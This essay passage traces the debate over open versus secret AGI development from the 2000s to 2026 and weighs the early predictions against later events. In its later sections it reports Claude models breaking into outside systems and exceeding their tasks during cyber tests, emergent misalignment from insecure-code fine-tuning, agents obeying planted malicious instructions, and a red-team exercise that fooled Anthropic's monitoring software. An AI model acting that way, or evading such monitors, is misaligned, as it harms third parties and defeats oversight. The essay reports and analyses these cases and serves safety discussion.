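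He compared secret AI to the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. The comparison supports his case for outside scrutiny, but not especially for open source, because engineers caught the company by measuring exhaust from cars on the road, without needing to see the code. He also asked, "But how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" This objection is harder to answer, because Alexander's story assumes that she is good, while a real developer would have to show it.

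### Goertzel: openness changes what gets built

Four days after Hibbard, Goertzel published *Transparent AGI* (2016) on his blog, Multiverse According to Ben. He conceded more than Hibbard had, writing that once a particular AGI exists, leaving it with a well-chosen group might be safer than spreading it widely. But he thought Alexander's argument wrongly assumed that the AGI already existed. He argued that an open project would attract a more varied group of people, free from the narrow goals of a business, and would therefore be more likely to build a robust and beneficial AGI.

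He also said there is a reasonable case for secrecy if the first AGI depends on a fairly simple trick that gives whoever knows it a dramatic advantage, provided the people who hold it are trustworthy. If AGI instead comes from combining many complicated components over many years, he thought secrecy would probably fail because employees change jobs and take their knowledge with them. A large community would also contribute much to such a system, including work on parts that no company needs for its business.

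Goertzel wanted to compare the total risk of each approach, including the risk that a group with good or merely commercial aims makes a disastrous mistake. He suggested that somebody draw a decision tree, but did not draw one himself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closed development carries a 5% chance of catastrophic misuse and, if that does not happen, a 40% chance of a catastrophic mistake. The total risk is 43%. If openness raises the chance of misuse to 20% but outside help halves the chance of a mistake, the total falls to 36% and openness is safer. If the chance of misuse is still 20% but outside help only reduces the chance of a mistake to 35%, the total rises to 48%.

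The case for openness depends on how much safer it makes the system, and Goertzel offered little evidence for this beyond the quality of Linux and similar projects. He noted that a careful group could take the public code and perfect its own version, but a careless group could use the same code and would finish sooner. He admitted that he had no "simple, knockout argument" for openness, and claimed only that his opponents had none against it. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the matter is obvious, but it doesn't answer Alexander's argument about a race for anyone who believes in the simple trick.

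Some of the petition's critics had predicted that big companies would buy any small group that made progress. Goertzel answered that some people could not be bought, because OpenCog's developers were too "crazy / idealistic" and OpenAI's backers were already rich.

### Bostrom's accounting

Bostrom gave the question its most careful treatment in a paper that circulated in 2016 and appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. He asked whether a little more openness would make the world better or worse, and found that the answer depended on the form of openness and the period considered.

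He thought almost any openness was good in the short term. Code costs next to nothing to copy, so releasing it lets more people benefit. Over a somewhat longer period the effect is less certain, because companies invest less if rivals can use their discoveries for free. But even a selfish laboratory has a reason to be open, since letting researchers publish and build a reputation helps it hire better people.

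The long-term dangers come mainly from competition. If everybody has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leaders from the rest, and more developers will be close to the front. Bostrom imagined a team that finishes its AI and needs another six months to build and test the controls. With a year's lead it can wait, but in a close race it must either skip the work or let somebody less careful overtake it. It faces the same choice if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Bostrom, Armstrong and Shulman had made a similar point about leads in an earlier model of an AI race.

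He accepted that a closer race would make it harder for one small group to monopolise AI, the outcome Musk had founded OpenAI to prevent. But he doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Laboratories that share code may build AIs with the same hidden flaw, and even a stable balance among AIs need not be good for people. He pointed out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

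Openness could even help a small group win. In Bostrom's illustration, an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher has a given idea at a rate of *r* per year. The probability that someone working alone for *y* years has a given idea is 1 − e^(−*ry*), and the probability of having all of them is that number raised to the power *k*. For a team of *n* people, the probability of having a given idea is 1 − e^(−*nry*). If *ry* is 0.1 and the team has ten members, the lone researcher has about a 9.5% chance of having a given idea, and the team about 63%. When everyone works in secret and three ideas are missing, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. When others have published two of the ideas and only one is missing, it is less than seven times as likely. Openness therefore favours small groups if the last obstacle is an idea, and rich companies and governments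 if it is computing power, as Hibbard had expected it to be.

| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | More people can use AI, and a monopoly is less likely | A closer race leaves less time for safety | Good in the near term, but possibly dangerous near the end |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can improve them and rivals can adopt them | They may reveal how the system works | Good if they reveal little else |
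| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust the project | He names none | Generally good |

Unlike sharing other work, sharing safety methods can make a rival's AI less dangerous without making it more powerful, so the leader keeps the lead that gives it time to be careful. Sharing test results does not strengthen a rival either, but the rival can learn from them how close it is to winning. Bostrom also thought outsiders were especially useful on safety. A team soon finds out if its AI cannot do a task, but it may believe the AI is safe until something goes wrong, so it needs people who don't share its hopes more for judging safety than for judging ability.

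The answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a strong reason to want powerful AI soon. Anyone who gives equal weight to future generations should care much more about avoiding extinction, which Bostrom thought a closer race would probably make harder.

Bostrom described almost exactly the course OpenAI later took. A project might publish freely while advanced AI is far away, since its early discoveries would spread anyway, and stop publishing when the danger becomes serious. It would then get most of the benefits of openness and few of the drawbacks. But he argued that if a project can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness cannot assure anybody that it will share the final result.

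Safety researchers did not converge on his view. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement both among them and outside the field. A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that the company had done harm by becoming a credible rival to DeepMind, which gave DeepMind a reason to hurry, and by publishing work that made it easier for others to join the race. Closed development would have addressed only the second harm.

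### OpenAI becomes less open

Within a month of the launch, OpenAI's leaders had discussed sharing less of their work. Musk had received an email that criticised the company's enthusiasm for open source and linked to Alexander's essay. On 2 January 2016 Sutskever wrote about it to Musk, Altman and their colleague Greg Brockman. He accepted Alexander's reasoning and wrote that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one and a hard takeoff occurred, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. OpenAI published Sutskever's message in March 2024, and Willison (2024) reproduced the main passage.

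He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

Three weeks after telling the public that anything OpenAI made would be available to everyone, its leaders privately treated this openness as temporary. Their safety reason looks sincere, since they did not mean for outsiders to read the email. But people who joined or supported OpenAI because it was open did not know that openness was partly a way to attract them. Hibbard and Goertzel were among those who praised OpenAI that spring.

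The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 made the change official. OpenAI still published most of its research, but expected concerns about safety and security to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to Bostrom's distinction. The charter also promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it, which suggests it was worried about a race.

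In February 2019 OpenAI withheld a finished model for the first time. The model, GPT-2, was trained on text from eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any passage in fluent English. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

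Yudkowsky and Alexander had written about different dangers. Nobody thought GPT-2 would undergo a hard takeoff, and OpenAI worried more about a Dr. Evil, such as a spammer, than about a Dr. Amoral. The episode also tested, on a small scale, Goertzel's claim that such secrets do not last, and the claim held up well. In August 2019 two graduate students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The absence of misuse could mean that the delay gave others time to prepare for fluent machine-written text, or that the danger was small from the start.

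By then OpenAI had a second, commercial reason to withhold its work. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn a limited return. OpenAI said that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Hibbard had argued that enormous computing needs made it safe to publish code, but those needs led OpenAI to take on investors, who needed it to have something to sell. Goertzel had been right that OpenAI's founders were already rich, but they could not afford the computers themselves.

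### MIRI keeps its ideas private

MIRI had no model to withhold and nothing to sell, but in November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most new results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. In 2013 Muehlhauser had expected to decide case by case whether to publish, but Soares now required a justification for publishing.

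Soares said that MIRI was trying to become less confused about how intelligent systems work, and that this understanding might also help people build more powerful AI. Researchers could seldom tell in advance which ideas would have that effect. He had noticed some of them avoiding promising ideas because they might have to worry about the consequences of sharing them. If they knew a result would stay private, they could think freely first and judge the danger later. They would also spend less time explaining unfinished work to strangers.

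The policy shows a problem with Bostrom's advice to share safety methods, because MIRI believed that its safety research and the knowledge needed to build AGI were often the same. MIRI still published some of its work. That autumn, two of its researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, published a long illustrated introduction to the problems of an AI that is part of the world it reasons about.

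MIRI's donors could not see the private research they were paying for, and outside critics could not check it for mistakes. In December 2020 MIRI reported that this research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Because the work was private, there is no way to tell whether outside readers would have told them so earlier, suggested something better, or had nothing useful to add.

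### The founding promise in court

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024. In his first complaint, he accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement to develop AGI openly and for the benefit of humanity. He withdrew it and filed another in federal court that August. By the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, his claims were about money. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a business. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put his early contributions to OpenAI at $38 million. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026).

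On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported their finding that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put him outside a three-year limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

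The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI promised to publish its code, or whether it broke any promise. The documents are more informative, although *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported no decisive contract or message after two weeks of testimony. The announcement and the certificate of incorporation expressed an intention to share, with exceptions, and Sutskever's email showed that Musk had agreed to widen those exceptions. This evidence weakens any claim that OpenAI deceived Musk about openness in particular, but not a claim that it misled members of the public who had only Altman's interview to go by.

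Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Another of his lawsuits is due for trial in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report. In that case, two of his companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026. The case does not concern the founding promise, and as of late November 2026 no court had ruled on what that promise required.

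## 2020 to 2026: how the predictions have fared

While OpenAI was sharing less of its work, other companies began to give trained models away. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta released the next version publicly that July and let most businesses use it. By early 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing models close to the best American ones, and that August OpenAI followed with two smaller models. People in the 2000s had argued mostly about source code, but these companies released working models and withheld much of the information about how they were made.

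### Weights, source code and the price of a computer

Hibbard wanted a design that anyone could examine. In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), he asked developers to publish source code, design documents, training procedures, and the goals and instructions that owners give their systems. Companies can release weights without publishing any of these, and most keep their training data private. Outsiders then have the finished network but can't see what its programmers rewarded.

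The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, made a similar distinction when it defined open-source AI in October 2024. Under its definition, an open-source AI must come with its weights, its training code, and enough information about its data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models do not meet this definition. The OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI published with their code and data, come much closer to what Hibbard had in mind.

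Weights do provide a machine that already works, which is missing from Hibbard's list. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. A server with eight such chips would have needed about 40 years to complete that run, but a server with eight slightly newer chips can run the finished model.

| What a developer releases | What an outsider can do | What it costs the outsider |
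|---|---|---|
| Training code and data | Look for mistakes in what the programmers rewarded | Little to read, but often millions of dollars to use |
| Weights | Run, test, alter and look inside the finished model | A laptop for a small model, a powerful server for a large one |
| Access through a website | Ask questions, within the developer's limits | A subscription, or nothing |

Hibbard replied to Alexander in 2016 that an amateur could not afford to run a human-level AI. This argument still holds for open training code, but it is much weaker for open weights, because the developer has already paid for the training and anyone who downloads the weights pays only to run the model. Computing power still limits the scale at which they can use it, whereas a company with 100,000 chips can run thousands of copies at once.

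### Who builds the strongest systems

In 2003 Hibbard expected corporations and governments to own the most dangerous AIs, on $5 billion computers. Events strongly support him. As of December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable public models and keep the weights private. A single data centre for such models can cost more than $5 billion. He also expected corporate owners to put profit first. This is harder to judge, but they are under pressure to do so. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe.

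Closed companies lead AI development, but this is poor evidence for Yudkowsky's plan. He wanted a small team, while the leading companies employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars. They look more like the well-funded researchers he feared in 2004.

Goertzel's hope that a public project would reach AGI first has fared worse. No system built on OpenCog has come close to the leading language models. Even the companies that publish weights train their models in-house, without volunteers. The evidence so far is against a Linux-style route to AGI.

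Open-weight models are nevertheless close behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that they trailed the best closed models by about a year, and in October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months on an index of many benchmarks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, described a test that an American AI company reported in September 2026. In that test, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had been thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

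The lag is at least five months, because Anthropic must have finished Mythos Preview some time before announcing it. The company that made the comparison may compete with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST separately identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

Businesses have widely adopted Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company's assistant, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor guide to how far the models have spread.

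The Republican chairmen of the two committees want to slow US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counted 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an American programme to build open-weight alternatives. The chairmen thus think the United States should supply open models itself. They also warned that Chinese models may not stay open. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

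The House Homeland Security Committee attributed part of China's progress to copying. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce the models' abilities. Goertzel and Pitt warned in 2012 that closed projects would leak. They did not mention customers as a route, but their general prediction has held up, because a rival can learn from the answers a company sells.

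One commenter in the 2010 LessWrong argument expected shared code to make it less likely that a single group would get far ahead. A gap of a few months fits that expectation, although copying and Chinese state support have also narrowed the gap. It fits Bostrom's fear of a close race equally well, but nobody can tell from its size whether the leaders are skipping safety work because the race is close.

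The disagreement about takeoff is unsettled. Several companies have improved their models over years at roughly similar rates, and millions of people got used to talking to computers along the way, as Hibbard predicted in 2008. But Yudkowsky expected the sudden rise to begin once AI could do much of the work of improving AI, so gradual progress before that stage isn't evidence for or against it. That stage may only now be starting. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

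### Misuse and accidents

Goertzel and Pitt doubted in 2012 that terrorists would gain much from published AGI work, because few of them could turn research into a working system. That reassurance has held up poorly for ordinary crime. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024. Its analysts thought offenders had adapted freely available models, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

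Criminals have used closed models too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it described a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government. The group attacked about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases, and used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work.

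Harm from open models is easier to miss, so counting these cases is a poor way to compare them. Anthropic could describe the attacks because it can examine how customers use Claude, but nobody keeps such records for a copy on a criminal's own server. The clearer difference is that the developer of a closed model can control who uses it. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, it could reserve the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers at first, as Axios reported, whereas DeepSeek cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

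Hibbard in 2008 and Altman in 2015 both hoped that good AIs would contain bad ones. The evidence is mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August 2026 the signatories of an open letter on cyber defence expected more AI attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months, but added that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. As of December 2026 nobody had used an open or closed model to cause destruction on the scale that worried Goertzel in 2010, so the worst predictions about misuse are untested.

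Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that he worried more about accidents than malice, and in 2026 several accidents happened at closed companies. In July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. In each, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but mistakenly connected it to the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested another model, Claude Mythos 5, on retrieving hidden data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment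 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

None of these accidents was a catastrophe. The people responsible meant well in every case, which supports Yudkowsky's view of where danger comes from. The accidents also weaken the hope that a closed, safety-minded team will be careful enough, because Anthropic presents itself as such a team and an incorrect network setting defeated its precautions.

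### What outsiders have been able to check

Advocates of openness predicted that outsiders would find faults that insiders missed or hid. Open weights have let researchers study models in ways they could not through a website. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained several models further on code with security flaws. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave people. The researchers found the effect in GPT-4o, which OpenAI lets customers train further, and in an open model from Alibaba.

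That June Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion weights. They recorded the activity inside these networks and found a pattern that accompanied the malicious answers. When they removed it, most of those answers disappeared, even in models that had learned the behaviour from different training data. Outsiders could not have done this with GPT-4o. The work also comes closer to Hibbard's purpose than reading source code would, because it examines what a network has learned to do.

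Open weights also let a government test a model without its developer's cooperation. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on several DeepSeek models that it had run on its own computers. Agents based on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

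Outsiders need a company's consent to examine its closed models, and METR has obtained broader consent over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment from that assessment. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it could also have read the researcher's notes. Companies can read much of what their models write while reasoning, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the software in the same way. An outsider with only a description of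 the software might have missed both the weakness and the reason it was less serious than it seemed.

METR's review in October 2026 is the most direct test of whether the public can rely on what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

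A careful member of the public would therefore have formed too favourable an impression. This supports Hibbard's claim that people should not have to take insiders' word for what they are doing. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It did neither, but a company with more to hide might have used the veto.

Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information was commercially sensitive and some could help malicious people. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential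 information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is the least explicit step in Yudkowsky's old argument, and it is now company policy. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR has less reason to flatter the company, but it is far from the public examination Hibbard wanted.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic had found three break-ins when it searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. Its staff found the records that led to a fourth only while gathering material to share with METR. They then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

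### A discovery worth hiding

In 2012 Muehlhauser wanted to keep part of the Singularity Institute's research secret, but he gave no rule for deciding which part. AI companies have since had to make that decision about real discoveries. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

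Anthropic had been more open that summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature method, and another on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. At the end of November the company also published mathematical results about lattice cryptography, which underlies many newer codes. It seems to decide what to publish by whether an attack would work on something people now depend on. This rule is narrower and clearer than Muehlhauser's, and outsiders can at least see what the company releases under it.

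The secrecy is only partial. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) quoted Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk. These two methods protect most web traffic and online banking. The warning is an example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard, because it directs attackers to these methods. But users also need the warning to know which encryption to replace.

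A day earlier, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supported careful disclosure of attacks on systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptography owes its strength largely to decades of open inquiry and hostile scrutiny, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The two companies cited her with approval. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies' own announcement supports her point about discoveries spreading, since two laboratories had found such weaknesses independently.

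Goertzel's claim that secrets of this kind don't last also gets some support here. But the companies needed secrecy only for a limited time. Replacement methods already exist, and both companies plan to move their systems to them by the middle of 2027, which gives them a rough date after which disclosure should do much less harm. A team that withheld the design of an unsafe AGI would have no such date. The episode is good evidence for delaying publication while people fix a problem, but it has little bearing on whether anyone could keep an AGI design secret indefinitely.

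### Laws that require disclosure

In 2006, Yudkowsky left open the possibility of a law requiring developers to report their safety strategies publicly. Three American states have since passed laws of roughly this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about serious dangers.

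New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

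None of the three requires a company to publish code or weights. They require openness about safety methods and how a project governs itself, the kinds Bostrom thought least likely to help a rival. California also lets companies redact trade secrets and details that could threaten public safety, so the examples that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring might have been left out of a published framework too. Illinois's auditors may therefore matter more than any document the companies write about themselves.

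State laws also indirectly test Yudkowsky's early claim that federal AI rules would be unworkable. Developers can evidently comply with this modest form of regulation by writing frameworks and filing reports. It is too early to know whether the laws prevent accidents, and no disclosure law can control a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded.

### Where the participants stand now

Hibbard has become more insistent on openness. In his 2023 article he proposed that any AI that communicates with the public through the internet be completely transparent, and that democracies block any that is not. He worried most that companies in the advertising business would use AI to persuade people individually and through peer pressure. Some of his critics prefer auditors who keep the details from the public. Hibbard rejected this because regulators often come to serve the industries they regulate,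 and he thought the stakes too high to trust any small group.

METR's redacted assessments are very close to the arrangement Hibbard rejected. His own proposal has a different gap, since it applies only to systems that talk to the public. The models that found the weaknesses in cryptography were unreleased, so under it their developers could have kept everything about them private. He answered the objection about "bad guys" by saying that they too would have to be transparent to get online, but it seems optimistic to expect people who break into banks to comply. In June 2025 Hibbard noted on his website that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was advocating transparency. Amodei wanted companies to disclose their safety policies and tests, which is far less than Hibbard asks for.

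Goertzel is still building AGI in the open. In 2023 he and many colleagues published *OpenCog Hyperon*, which describes OpenCog's successor. Hyperon has the same kind of shared memory as the old system, along with a new programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored in that memory as data, so the system can inspect and rewrite its own code, much as Yudkowsky had wanted Flare to allow in 2001. Goertzel plans to run Hyperon across many independently owned computers through SingularityNET, a network he helped found, so that no single company or government controls it. This is a version of the volunteer network in his and Pitt's seventh proposal. Hyperon has not yet shown abilities close to those of the leading closed models, so it is not yet evidence that his plan for open AGI works.

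In October 2025 Goertzel replied to Yudkowsky's latest book with an essay, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He argued that Yudkowsky treats intelligence as pure optimisation and leaves out the experience and relationships through which a mind acquires its values. He expected the way people build AGI to shape what it cares about, and he preferred a decentralised, cooperative effort to a race among corporations and armies. He held largely the same view in 2010, and the behaviour of language models has not settled the question. They learn a good deal of human morality from their training text, as he might have hoped, but the experiments with insecure code show that a little further training can easily disrupt it.

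Yudkowsky no longer argues that a careful private team should build AGI first. In 2022 he published a list, drafted five years earlier, of six things an adequate AGI project would need. The list still included closed research and strong security, alongside trustworthy leadership. He has since given up on projects of every kind. In March 2023 he wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down all large AI training runs. His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everybody, whoever built it.

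The two men want an international agreement under which nobody could own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without inspection. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more powerful and efficient AI methods, which goes well beyond any limit on publication that Yudkowsky asked for in the 2000s. Their proposal would stop closed laboratories as well as open ones, and it relies on government inspectors and public pressure, the remedy Hibbard had urged on Yudkowsky in 2003.
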